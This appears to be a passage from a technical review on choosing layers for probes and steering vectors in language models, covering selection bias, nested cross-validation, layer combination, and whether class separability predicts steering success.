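*Emotion2Skill* measured the emotion profile only at every second layer from 16 to 28 of the 36-layer model, so the true peak could lie outside that range. The measured peak at layer 24 is also shallow, since accuracy at layer 28 was only 2.1 points lower. The method compares directions by cosine similarity, so any shared offset that remains in the activations favours the same emotions for every text. Some of the variation in accuracy between layers may therefore come from this offset, which a trained probe could correct for.

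Skean and colleagues average over several kinds of task, which respond to different properties of the activations. Classification tasks use a trained classifier, which can ignore an outlier coordinate. Clustering and reranking tasks compare distances or angles directly, so outliers and offsets can affect them. Some of the middle layers' advantage could therefore come from smaller outliers and offsets rather than from richer information. That advantage still helps anyone who uses the vectors for search without processing them first.

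*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) observes that studies of layers measure very different things, from probe targets to geometric quantities, and therefore applies three families of measures to the same models and tasks. Finding out why scores peak at different layers requires this kind of design, which changes one thing at a time. Zhu and colleagues' comparison comes close, because it kept the task fixed, and the peak still moved from 34 per cent of the model's depth to between 56 and 65 per cent. That shift is larger than the gap between the middle of a network and the two-thirds point reported for emotions, so the gap is weak evidence that emotions form later than other concepts.

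Zhu and colleagues prefer layer 21 because the scores based on three distances all peak there and the groups' scatter did not differ significantly at that layer. The shared peak is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three distances respond to differences in vector length between inputs, and all three peaks moved when rescaling removed those differences. The ratio of between-group to within-group variation was only slightly higher at layer 21 with Euclidean distance (6.91) than at layer 40 with cosine distance (6.37), and the smallest group has only eight descriptions. Zhu and colleagues tested layer 21 on new texts but did not test the later candidates. Testing them all would have been the most direct way to choose between them.

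A profile may also have more than one peak. Henry measured seven concepts in 35 models and found an average of 2.2 peaks per concept in each model. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the score for the order of events peaked at layers 4 and 12. Henry counts any peak that rises by at least 0.5 per cent of the maximum and merges those separated by very shallow valleys, so some of the smaller peaks could be sampling error. But when two real peaks have similar heights, a small change in the score or the preprocessing can change which is higher. The "best layer" can then move by a third of the network's depth even though the curve has barely changed.

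## What goes wrong when the layer is chosen after seeing the test results?

When two layers separate the classes almost equally well, the one that scores higher may do so by chance. A researcher who computes the test score at every layer and reports the best one therefore tends to pick a layer whose score is higher than it should be. The reported score is too high on average, even if the estimate at each layer is unbiased.

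### The size of the bias

Suppose a probe has a true AUROC of 0.80 at all 32 layers of a model, and the test set has 100 examples per class. The standard error, SE, is the typical distance between the measured AUROC and the true one. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, estimate it with a formula by Hanley and McNeil:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

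Here A is the AUROC, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of positive and negative examples, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). In the example, SE² is about 0.00098, so the standard error is 0.031.

If the errors at different layers were independent, the largest of the 32 would average about 2.07 standard errors above zero. The highest-scoring layer would appear to have an AUROC of about 0.865, although no layer has a true AUROC above 0.80.

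In practice the errors in the layers' scores are correlated, because the researcher measures every layer on the same test inputs. If the sample contains unusually easy statements, the score rises at every layer. Neighbouring layers have especially similar errors because the residual stream carries most of each activation forward. A false statement that is misclassified at layer 14 is usually misclassified at layer 15 too.

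To allow for this, we can split each layer's error into a part that all layers share and a part specific to that layer. If the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the shared part has variance ρ × SE² and the specific part has variance (1 − ρ) × SE². The shared part moves the whole profile up or down and averages zero, so it has no influence on which layer wins. Only the specific parts matter for the choice, which gives

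average excess ≈ c × SE × √(1 − ρ)

where c is the average maximum of independent standard normal numbers, one per layer.

| Layers compared | c | Excess with independent errors | Excess with a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.048 | 0.015 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.065 | 0.021 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 0.076 | 0.024 |

Using a single ρ is a simplification, since distant layers have less similar errors than neighbours.

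An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval around the best layer's score does not account for the layer having been chosen because it scored highest. In the example with 32 layers, the interval would contain the true value of 0.80 in only about 44 per cent of samples if the layers' errors were independent, and in about 91 per cent if the errors had a correlation of 0.9.

The example has a perfectly flat profile, which inflates the reported score the most. If only five layers are close to the best, the others are unlikely to be chosen, and c falls to about 1.16. With a flat profile, though, the choice of layer can't hurt performance on new data, because every layer is equally good. Suppose instead that one layer has a true AUROC of 0.82 and the other 31 have 0.80, with a correlation of 0.9. The researcher would find the better layer only about half the time, but choosing another would lower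 the AUROC on new data by just 0.02. Test scores can therefore give a fairly good idea of how well a probe works while leaving the location of the peak very uncertain.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Brain imaging has the same problem on a larger scale, because a typical scan divides the brain into about 100,000 small cubes called voxels. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) use the term "double dipping" for choosing where to look and measuring the effect there with the same data. They examined all 134 functional MRI studies that five leading journals published in 2008. At least 57 (42 per cent) contained an analysis in which the choice could distort the result. The distortion may be small or may not affect the main claim, so they did not conclude that all 57 studies were wrong.

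Kriegeskorte and colleagues also showed how large this effect can be. People in a scanner viewed pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels that responded differently in any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. The classifier recognised both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

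Selecting the voxels without using the test runs reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real scans, it also reduced accuracy for the kind of judgement to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75 per cent and remained significant.

Splitting the data didn't help in the original analysis because the selected voxels already had chance differences that appeared in both halves. A researcher who selects single coordinates can make the same mistake. Suppose 200 activations, each with 4,096 independent coordinates, are randomly labeled, 100 in each class. The researcher keeps the 50 coordinates with the highest Fisher scores on all 200 activations, then trains a difference-of-means probe on half of the activations and tests it on the rest. The held-out AUROC would be about 0.95, although the true value is 0.5. *When Answers Stray from Questions* avoids this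 by computing its coordinate scores on the training set alone.

Choosing among 32 layers is much less risky than choosing among thousands of coordinates, but the same rule applies. According to Kriegeskorte and colleagues, selection is safe if the quantity used to select is independent of the result when there is no real effect. Choosing a layer by the average length of its vectors, without using the labels, would meet this condition, but choosing it by test AUROC would not.

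### Tuning and nested cross-validation

Cross-validation gives a biased result if the researcher tries several settings and reports the lowest error, even though every score comes from examples that the probe was not trained on. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias on artificial data resembling measurements of gene activity. Each dataset had 40 samples and 6,000 features, with no difference between the two classes, so the true error of any classifier was 50 per cent.

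For each dataset, they tried a range of settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error. That error was below 30 per cent in 18.5 per cent of the datasets for a method that compares each sample with the class means, and in 38 per cent for a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a wide margin. Guessing the classes of 40 samples by coin toss gives an error below 30 per cent about 0.3 per cent of the time.

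The layer is a setting in this sense, so the remedy they tested, nested cross-validation, applies to it directly. With five folds, the procedure is:

1. Set aside one fold of the data for testing.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation at every layer on the other four folds, and choose the best layer.
3. Train a probe at that layer on all four folds, and test it on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds set aside, and average the five test scores.

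With five outer and five inner folds, nested cross-validation on a 32-layer model takes 800 fits to choose the layers and 5 more for the tests. Varma and Simon found that the nested estimate was very close to the true error, whether or not the classes differed.

The five rounds may choose different layers, so the average describes the whole procedure, including the choice, rather than any one layer. If the rounds choose layers 12, 13, 12, 14 and 12, the researcher can be much more confident about where the peak is than if they choose 8, 21, 13, 27 and 16. For the final probe, the researcher runs the same selection once more on all the data.

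Tuning can also make the classifier itself worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, drew 1,000 small samples of 64 points each and adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validated error. On average, that error kept falling throughout the tuning, but the error on new data fell for 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because further tuning fitted the settings to chance features of the sample.

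They conclude that low variance is at least as important as lack of bias in a score used for selection. A bias of the same size in every layer, such as the 1/n in trace SNR, doesn't harm the choice of layer, but noise does. The need for low variance is also a reason to prefer AUROC to accuracy, which changes only when an example crosses the threshold.

Cawley and Talbot also found that this kind of overfitting often affected performance as much as the choice of learning algorithm did. So it is unfair to compare one probe at the best of 32 layers with another at a single fixed layer. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge a milder version of this problem. They chose their detection layers with a difference-of-means probe, then compared that probe with logistic regression at the same layers, although logistic regression might have done better at another layer.

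### Less visible uses of the test data

A researcher can fix the layer properly and still use the test set to choose other settings, such as the token position, the score or the preprocessing. Choosing among all 384 combinations of three token positions, four scores and 32 layers raises c from 2.07 to about 2.95. The excess can grow by more than this increase suggests, since errors at different token positions are probably less correlated than errors at neighbouring layers.

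Sadeghi and Becker compared reading the last token with averaging over all the relevant tokens. They chose the best direction for each method on one held-out part of the data and measured AUROC on another, so the test results could not influence the choice. Averaging raised the AUROC for detecting positive reviews by 0.006 to 0.015 in three models, and in two of them the 95 per cent interval for the gain excluded zero. None of these gains was significant after a correction for all 18 comparisons they had run.

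It is often hard to reconstruct afterwards whether a choice was made before or after seeing the results. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* discusses an early study of electrical brain responses in which the researchers chose time windows after inspecting the curves, much as someone might choose a layer from a plot, and commends the study for stating this openly. More often, researchers alternate between preliminary plots and preliminary tests for months and lose track of which came first.

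Computing a separability score on the test activations also uses the test labels. If a researcher picks the layer with the highest d' on the test set and then reports that layer's test AUROC, the choice is nearly equivalent to picking the layer with the highest test AUROC, even if the researcher never compared AUROC across layers. Both scores measure the same separation on the same examples.

Selecting the inputs can distort a profile too. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of dividing neurons by their activity before a treatment. The neurons in the low group then appear to become more active, partly because some of their low readings were noise. If a researcher keeps only the statements that a probe at layer 10 got wrong, accuracy at layer 10 on those statements is zero by construction. Every other layer will look better, even if all the layers are equally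 good.

Reusing public test sets spreads these effects across papers. Bajwa and Poesio use test sets from earlier probe papers and take their logistic regression settings from one of those papers. This makes results comparable, and nothing suggests that it distorted theirs. But if researchers choose a setting because it does well on a test set, and a later paper reports results with that setting on the same test set, the later results are biased even though its authors didn't choose the setting themselves.

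### How two recent papers handle the choice

Bajwa and Poesio chose the earliest layer with the highest five-fold cross-validated AUROC on their training data. The folds were "pair-aware", meaning both members of a matched pair always went into the same fold. They didn't use the evaluation sets to choose the layer, so the choice couldn't inflate the scores on those sets.

The exact layer still means little when many layers score almost equally well. For deception, the cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13, so the tie rule picked layer 12. The chosen layers for sycophancy and high-stakes conversations were 19 and 20. Bajwa and Poesio interpret this order as a sign that more complex behaviours become readable at later layers. This evidence is weak because the deception probe was also almost perfect at layers 19 and 20. It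 would be better to compare the layers at which AUROC first rises for each behaviour than the layers at which it peaks.

Even a well-established peak doesn't show where a network identifies a class. In TabPFN-3, a model for tabular data, Gong and colleagues could read the class with a linear probe by layer 2, but the gap between the two most likely classes widened mainly near the output, at layer 23.

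Sadeghi and Becker avoided the selection problem by choosing the layer in advance. They probed three models at about 44 per cent of their depth, and only then checked ten depths between one eighth and seven eighths. The probes detected whether an answer was true, whether a review was positive and whether the model could answer a question correctly. In every case, the AUROC at the fixed layer was within 0.006 of the best of the ten.

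At each layer, they had tried several directions and kept the one with the highest AUROC on the held-out data, which could have inflated the scores. To check this for truth and sentiment, they chose the directions again on one part of the held-out data and measured AUROC on the other. The fixed layer's AUROC was still within 0.006 of the best layer's, so choosing the layer after seeing the results would have gained little. If anything, this gap overstates the gain, because they did not choose the best layer on separate data, and the highest of ten measured scores is slightly too high.

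### When the bias matters

The formula explains why choosing the layer after seeing the test results could make so little difference in that sweep. The truth probes had 2,938 held-out answers and AUROCs near 0.96, so the standard error was about 0.004. With ten depths, the excess would be about 0.006 if the errors were independent and 0.002 at a correlation of 0.9. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, about seven answers belong to each question, so the real standard error is larger. Even if it were 2.6 times as large, the limit for groups of seven, the excess at a correlation of 0.9 would be about 0.005.

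Choosing the best layer by its test score overestimates its performance more when there are few positive examples, even if there are many negatives. With a true AUROC of 0.80, 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, the standard error is about 0.085. The best of 32 layers would then score about 0.06 too high if the layers' errors had a correlation of 0.9, and 0.17 too high if the errors were independent. With 1,000 examples in each class, these overestimates fall to 0.006 and 0.02.

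The bias can be serious under distribution shift, when the new inputs differ systematically from the training data, because the shifted test sets are often small. One of the two deception sets that Bajwa and Poesio use has only 54 examples. If the true AUROC had been 0.80 and they had picked the best layer on that set, the result would have been about 0.04 too high if the layers' errors had a correlation of 0.9, and about 0.13 too high if the errors were independent.

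Distribution shift also makes it more tempting to choose a layer using the test set. Ten layers that are indistinguishable on the training data may differ a lot on new data, so the one chosen in training can perform poorly there. A researcher who then searches the test set for a better layer may well find one, but needs other data to measure how good it is. It is better to collect validation examples from the new kind of text before the search starts. The high-stakes test set, with 2,984 conversations, is large enough to split into one part for choosing the layer and another for testing it.

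### A protocol

The following steps keep the choice separate from the test:

1. Divide the prompts into training, validation and test sets before computing any scores. Keep matched pairs, rewordings and questions about the same fact together. If the probe will face a different kind of text, include some in the validation set and other examples of it in the test set.
2. Write down the candidates: the layers, token positions, scores and kinds of preprocessing, and a rule for ties.
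3. Compute the scores by cross-validation on the training data, or train on those data and compute the scores on the validation set. Calculate means, standard deviations and principal axes from the training part of each split only.
4. Choose the layer, then freeze it together with the probe's direction and threshold.
5. Run the test once at that layer. Compute a confidence interval by resampling whole prompts.
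6. Publish the score at every layer, with intervals. Computing the full test profile is harmless at this stage, provided that the choice doesn't change.
7. Compare the peak with the highest peaks that arise under shuffled labels.

Treating related examples as independent is a common error in the first and fifth steps. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found this error in 12 per cent of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36 per cent. If the dataset is too small to split into three parts, nested cross-validation can replace the separate validation and test sets.

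Publishing the whole layer profile follows a long-standing practice in brain imaging. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that mapping the entire brain avoids selection, because researchers treat all locations equally and correct for how many there are. A full layer profile likewise lets readers see whether the chosen layer stands out or scores about the same as its neighbors.

The last step extends the shuffling test from one layer to the choice among many. The researcher shuffles the labels, recomputes the score at every layer with those shuffled labels, and records only the highest score. After 999 shuffles, the real peak is significant at the 5 per cent level if at most 49 of the recorded maxima equal or exceed it. Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the correlations between layers, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate ρ.

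With 100 examples per class and labels that carry no information, 95 per cent of AUROCs at a single layer fall below about 0.57. For the highest AUROC among 32 layers, that limit rises to about 0.59 if the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.9, and to about 0.62 if the errors are independent. A highest AUROC of 0.58 would therefore look significant against the single-layer limit but not against the 32-layer limit. Any other layer above the 32-layer limit is also significant after allowing for the number of layers.

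If a score's null value or noise varies between layers, as with in-sample d', a few layers can produce most of the maxima. Subtracting the mean of each layer's shuffled scores and dividing by their standard deviation puts the layers on the same scale.

Boulesteix and Strobl, in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, used the same idea to study the choice among classification methods. According to Boulesteix, they shuffled the labels in real colon and prostate cancer data and computed cross-validated error rates for many accepted methods. The lowest of those error rates shows how successful a researcher could appear even when the labels are unrelated to the data.

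This test shows whether any layer separates the classes, but checking whether the peak layer is better than its neighbours requires the bootstrap by prompt. If the best-scoring layer ranges from 11 to 20 across the bootstrap draws, reporting that range is more honest than reporting a single layer.

### Combining layers instead of choosing one

If the aim is a good detector, the researcher can use several layers at once. Since the k layers with the highest scores are often near-identical neighbours, *When Answers Stray from Questions* selects layers one at a time by an adjusted score:

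adjusted score = score × (1 − λ × largest absolute cosine similarity to a chosen layer)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1 and layer 20 was picked first. Layer 21 has a score of 0.29 and a cosine similarity of 0.98 to layer 20, so its adjusted score is 0.006. Layer 10 has a score of 0.12, but its similarity is 0.5, so its adjusted score is 0.06 and it is picked next. Because the similarity compares the average vectors of the two layers, it can reflect an offset that all inputs share, even if the layers carry different information about the classes.

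The paper compared ways of choosing five of the 40 layers in Qwen3-14B to detect hallucinated answers to trivia questions:

| Choice of five layers | Layers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Last five | 35–39 | 0.843 |
| Highest scores | 19–23 | 0.849 |
| Random | Various | 0.865 |
| Evenly spaced | 0, 10, 20, 29, 39 | 0.868 |
| Highest scores with penalty | 10, 19, 26, 33, 39 | 0.873 |

Using all 40 layers gave 0.870. Most of the gain over the top five came from spreading the layers out, which requires no scores. The penalised method beat evenly spaced layers by only 0.004, about the same as the variation the paper reports between random choices, and the comparison covers one model and one dataset. The comparison also omits the best single layer, so it doesn't show how much combining layers helped.

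*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* removes redundancy more directly. It sets aside a fifth of the training data and fits a penalised linear regression to the labels at every layer. After choosing one layer, it subtracts from the others whatever that layer can predict linearly, then looks for the layer whose remainder best explains the errors still left. Further terms favour layers with evenly spread variance and well-separated class means.

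On a task that sorts requests into topics, a classifier on the last layer of the 22-layer language model ModernBERT was 78.1 per cent accurate. Four random layers gave 93.9 per cent, the new method gave 94.5 and the four layers with the best individual probes gave 94.6. Most of the improvement over the last layer therefore again required no careful selection. Choosing the layers with the best probes was worse than choosing at random in the hallucination comparison, but not here. The new method's clearest advantage was speed, as it chose the layers in 5 seconds, while training the individual probes took 840.

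The paper also tried all 220 sets of three layers in a smaller model, BERT-base. Its method came within 1.2 percentage points of the best set on one task and 1.7 on another. The real shortfall is probably smaller, because the best of 220 measured accuracies is likely to be too high.

Another option is to learn each layer's weight during training. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, summarise all the tokens within each layer and then combine the layer summaries into one vector for a linear classifier. In detecting toxic prompts to Llama-3.2-3B, fixed pooling gave an F1 score of 73.5 per cent with about 3,000 trained parameters. A learned gate that weights each token and layer gave 80.5 per cent with about 100,000, and a more elaborate attention mechanism gave 84.5 per cent with 35 million. A separate toxicity classifier with 780 million parameters reached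 82.2 per cent.

These gains come from learning which tokens to use as well as which layers, so they don't measure the benefit of combining layers alone. The gate also can't select a single layer, because it limits each layer's raw score to between −1 and 1 before converting the scores to weights. With 29 layer summaries, no layer can receive more than about 21 per cent of the total weight.

Learned combinations of layers still leave settings to choose. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 configurations per dataset on validation data. Choosing a set of layers also involves many more options than choosing one, since there are 91,390 ways to pick four layers out of 40. With few labelled examples, a set fixed in advance, such as evenly spaced layers, avoids that search. The classifier can still overfit, because five layers of Qwen3-14B would give it 25,600 numbers per input.

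## Is the best-separated layer also the best layer to steer?

A detector only has to read an activation. Steering changes the activation, so it works only if the rest of the network responds to the change. The usual method adds the difference between the class means, Δ, multiplied by a strength α. For a small change,

effect on the output ≈ α × gᵀΔ

where g is the gradient, a vector that gives the rate at which the output rises as each number in the activation increases. The output might be a logit, the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Separability scores depend on Δ and on the scatter of the activations, but not on g.

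Suppose Δ is (2, 0) at two layers. At the first, the standard deviation along Δ is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.1, 3). At the second, the standard deviation is 2 and the gradient is (1.5, 0). D-prime is 4 at the first layer and 1 at the second, but adding Δ raises the output by 0.2 at the first and by 3 at the second. The first layer is therefore much better for a probe, but much worse for steering. The gradient along Δ can be small because no later layer uses the direction, or because a later layer cancels it. Bajwa and Poesio's steering layers came well before the best detection layer for two of three behaviours, which is consistent with this example.

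There are still two reasons to expect a link between separation and steering. First, when examples are limited, well-separated classes give a more accurate estimate of the direction. Second, adding Δ moves an activation by d' standard deviations, so the step is larger relative to ordinary variation when d' is higher. At a d' of 1, the shift is no bigger than the differences between inputs of the same class, which later layers process routinely, but at a d' of 4, it moves the activation to a region that its own class almost never reaches.

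### Well-separated behaviours are easier to steer

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun compared how well steering worked across the 36 datasets from his convergence test, again at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. He tested each vector on 500 two-choice questions not used to build it. D-prime correlated significantly with the average effect of steering, the share of questions on which steering backfired, and a ranking based on several steering strengths. Steering backfired on about a third of all questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

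In a dataset that was hard to steer, the two classes overlapped along the steering direction, but logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis found directions with little or no overlap. Braun fitted both classifiers to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and then plotted the same activations, so even random labels would have been separable. The plots therefore don't show that a classifier can read a behaviour that steering can't change.

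Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors for one behaviour could point in quite different directions, with average cosines between prompt types of 0.07 to 0.86, but the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer with most prompt types. This suggests that steerability depends heavily on the behaviour itself. All the measurements come from layer 13, so we can't use them to decide which layer to steer.

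Bhattarai and Alhanai also varied the layer. They measured steerability as the slope of the line relating steering strength to the logit of the desired answer minus that of the other answer. The table gives the correlation between this slope and four measures, across all combinations of dataset and layer. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the paired differences vary in.

| Measure | Range over six models | After control for dataset | After control for layer |
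|---|---|---|---|
| Trace SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Controlling for dataset matters most for choosing a layer, because it removes the differences between easy and hard behaviours. With this control, the correlation for trace SNR stays at 0.74, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is 0.56. The rank correlation is 0.72 with the control for layer instead, so trace SNR is better at ranking behaviours than at ranking layers.

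The top-scoring layer can also be a poor choice even when score and steering effect correlate strongly across layers. Suppose six layers have trace SNRs of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.25, and steering effects of 0, 0, 0.1, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2. The correlation is 0.91, because the three layers with little or no effect have much lower scores than the other three. But among those other three, the effect falls as the score rises, so the top-scoring layer gives only 60 per cent of the best effect.

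Part of the correlation may also come from the length of the vector. If Δ doubles while the scatter and the gradient stay the same, the trace SNR quadruples and the slope roughly doubles, even though the later layers are no more responsive.

### A test with a known direction

To find out why separation predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations by summing many fixed feature directions. One feature differed between the classes, and a random subset of the others acted as noise.

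The trace SNR closely tracked how well the difference of means matched the true direction. It correlated only weakly with the number of active noise features (rank correlation −0.33) and was unrelated to how much the feature directions overlapped (−0.01). The paper concludes that separation predicts steerability because it reflects how well the steering vector matches the behaviour's direction.

This can only be part of the explanation. With 250 examples per class, the earlier formula for the accuracy of an estimated direction gives a cosine of 0.91 at a trace SNR of 0.02 and 0.99 at 0.25. This gain is too small to explain why steering works several times better for some behaviours than for others. In real data, the difference of means can also contain other concepts that accompany the behaviour, and more examples don't remove those. The artificial activations have no later layers, so the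 test can't show whether a network would respond to a direction.

### Choosing the layer by d'

Hundia and colleagues tested d' directly as a way to choose layers. They used five behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for small immediate rewards, in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each behaviour they had 300 training, 50 validation and 50 test questions, all multiple-choice. A full search tried 22 layers (10 to 31) at five strengths, or 110 runs. They measured success as the share of the best layer's gain:

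share recovered = (chosen layer − unsteered) / (best layer − unsteered)

The layer with the highest d' recovered a median of 83 per cent. Testing the three layers with the highest d' and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy recovered 97 per cent, with 15 runs instead of 110. The second result therefore depends on a small steering test as well as d'.

Choosing a layer by d' sometimes fails, which the median does not show. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 0.36 without steering, 0.48 with steering at the highest-d' layer, 0.66 with the best of three, and 0.80 at the best layer. The highest-d' layer gave 27 per cent of the best layer's gain, and the best of three gave 68 per cent. For sycophancy in the same model, steering at the highest-d' layer lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.82.

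The median accuracy gap between the highest-d' layer and the best layer was 0.04, or two answers out of 50, which is smaller than the standard error of about 0.06 at an accuracy of 0.8. Hundia and colleagues also left out layers 0 to 9 because earlier work had found them hard to steer, so they didn't test whether d' would rule those layers out. They don't report how much a random or middle layer from the same range would recover. If steering works about equally well at many of the 22 layers, a random choice might recover a large share too.

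They also fed each steered answer back through the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint between the class means it fell on. For three behaviours, with a highest d' of roughly 5 to 10, this matched the actual answer almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.92 to 1.00. For the other two, with a highest d' of 1.7 to 2.5, the match was close to chance. Hallucination was one of the first three behaviours, yet its chosen layers fell furthest short of the best one.

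For open-ended text, Hundia and colleagues had each model write responses under opposite instructions, and another language model scored how strongly the steered text showed the behaviour. The results depended on which tokens supplied the activations:

| Source of the activations | Share recovered by the highest-d' layer | Best of the three highest |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
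| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

These are medians over 15 combinations of model and behaviour, with 32 test prompts for each behaviour. Here d' works well when the activations cover the whole response. When they came from only the last token of the response, steering at the layer with the highest d' had no effect on hallucination in Gemma-2-9B-IT (0.24 before and after), while steering at the best layer raised it to 0.74.

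### Readable at every layer, steerable at a few

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) argues that separability is the wrong thing to measure. He used prompts with one-token answers, such as "2 + 5 =", and steered towards one answer by adding the mean activation for that answer minus the mean for the others. In Gemma-2-2B, a logistic-regression probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers did not change the answer's probability.

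If the probe's task was to recognise the prompts with the chosen answer, its accuracy is less impressive than it seems. Between 88 and 99 per cent of the prompts in each of the five groups had some other answer, so always guessing "other" would score nearly as well. The arithmetic prompts give better evidence that the information is present before steering works. At layer 18, a small trained network followed by the model's own output step ranked the correct token first on 88 per cent of them.

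Billa's alternative uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output step directly to an activation from an earlier layer. It measures the share of prompts for which the correct token then gets the highest score, and it requires no training. For all five groups, this share was zero at layers 0 to 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

In four groups, steering at the layer where the measure was highest achieved at least 99.7 per cent of the best possible effect. In the fifth, geography, the measure was highest at layer 25, where the effect was only 0.1 per cent of that at layer 22. Across all groups and layers, the rank correlation between the measure and the steering effect was 0.78. Both tend to rise with depth, and the partial correlation controlling for depth was 0.51.

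The measure is used because the residual stream carries an added vector Δ straight to the output. If the later layers did not respond to Δ, the logits would change by roughly the output matrix multiplied by Δ. Steering would then favour the chosen token only if Δ already pointed towards that token's direction in the output matrix.

This direct route can't explain the multiple-choice results. Hundia and colleagues balanced their questions so that the answer showing the behaviour was A as often as B. The letters therefore largely cancel in Δ, and any push towards one letter would make the behaviour more likely on half the questions and less likely on the other half. Yet steering raised the share of answers showing a preference for immediate rewards in Gemma-2-9B-IT from 0.24 to 0.98. The later layers must have combined the vector with the content of each question.

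The direct route is more plausible for a single word such as "Spanish", which would explain why the best layers for such words are late. In an experiment on refusal, a behaviour rather than a word, Billa found a separability of 0.988 at the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and steering at that layer worked.

### LayerNavigator and TopoSteer

Two methods try to improve on separability by also using the paired differences. LayerNavigator, from Sun and colleagues, adds two terms:

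score = discriminability + consistency

Discriminability is the between/total ratio defined earlier, and consistency is the mean alignment in the table above. A layer with a d' of 2 and a mean alignment of 0.5 scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and one with a d' of 4 and a mean alignment of 0.1 scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The first layer scores higher even though its classes overlap more.

TopoSteer, from Nguyen and colleagues, treats a layer's standardised paired differences as points and joins them with the set of lines that has the smallest total length, called the minimum spanning tree. That length is the layer's score, and the method steers at the layers with the highest scores. For the four differences (2, 0), (3, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 3), the tree has lines of length 1, 1 and 2, so the score is 4. Moving all four points by the same amount doesn't change the score, but doubling their distances from their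 mean raises it to 8.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that this score and discriminability can rank layers in opposite ways. Keep the class means fixed and multiply every activation's deviation from its class mean by σ. The tree then becomes σ times as long, while discriminability becomes

B / (B + σ²W)

where B is the between-class scatter along the steering direction and W is the within-class scatter along it when σ is 1. If d' is 4 and the tree length is 10 at σ = 1, the scores change as follows:

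| σ | d' | Discriminability | Tree length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 40 |

The theorem covers changes in scatter at one layer with the standardisation held fixed. Real layers differ in other ways, so the same layer is sometimes best by both scores. Standardising also makes the tree shorter when the classes are further apart. For example, if every coordinate has a d' of 2, the tree is 1/√2 times as long as it would be with no separation.

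The theorem shows that the two scores disagree, but not that the tree length picks the right layer to steer. If two layers differ only in scatter, TopoSteer chooses the noisier one, where the steering vector is a less accurate estimate and represents individual pairs less well. Nguyen and colleagues don't derive a reason why such a layer should be better to steer. In one of their examples, each group of pairs is almost a single point at layer 0 and spreads out with depth, so the score may partly measure depth.

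### The effect of the answer format

Their strongest objection to discriminability concerns the two lobes that the Yes/No format creates. In the earlier example, tilting the mean difference 6 degrees towards the answer-word axis lowers discriminability from 0.50 to 0.33, and removing the axis restores it. In general, if the axis is also a principal axis of the within-class scatter, removing it raises discriminability only when the within-class variance along the axis is more than about twice that along the rest of the steering direction.

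The tree is less sensitive to the split because it needs only one long line to join the two lobes. For one behaviour in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the axis left the tree's five top-ranked layers unchanged. But a lower discriminability is still partly informative, because a tilted vector also pushes the model towards Yes or No on every question. Removing the axis moved LayerNavigator's ranking closer to TopoSteer's for only one of the six behaviours and further away for the others.

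### Where each method wins

Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on six behaviours, with about 700 training pairs and 100 test questions for each. They steered at one, two or three layers, always with a strength of 1. The table shows the probability, in per cent, of the answer that matches the behaviour, averaged over the six behaviours and the three layer counts. The last column is for a variant that first rescales every paired difference to length 1.

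| Model | Unsteered | Discriminability alone | Random | LayerNavigator | Tree length | Tree length, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 77.2 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
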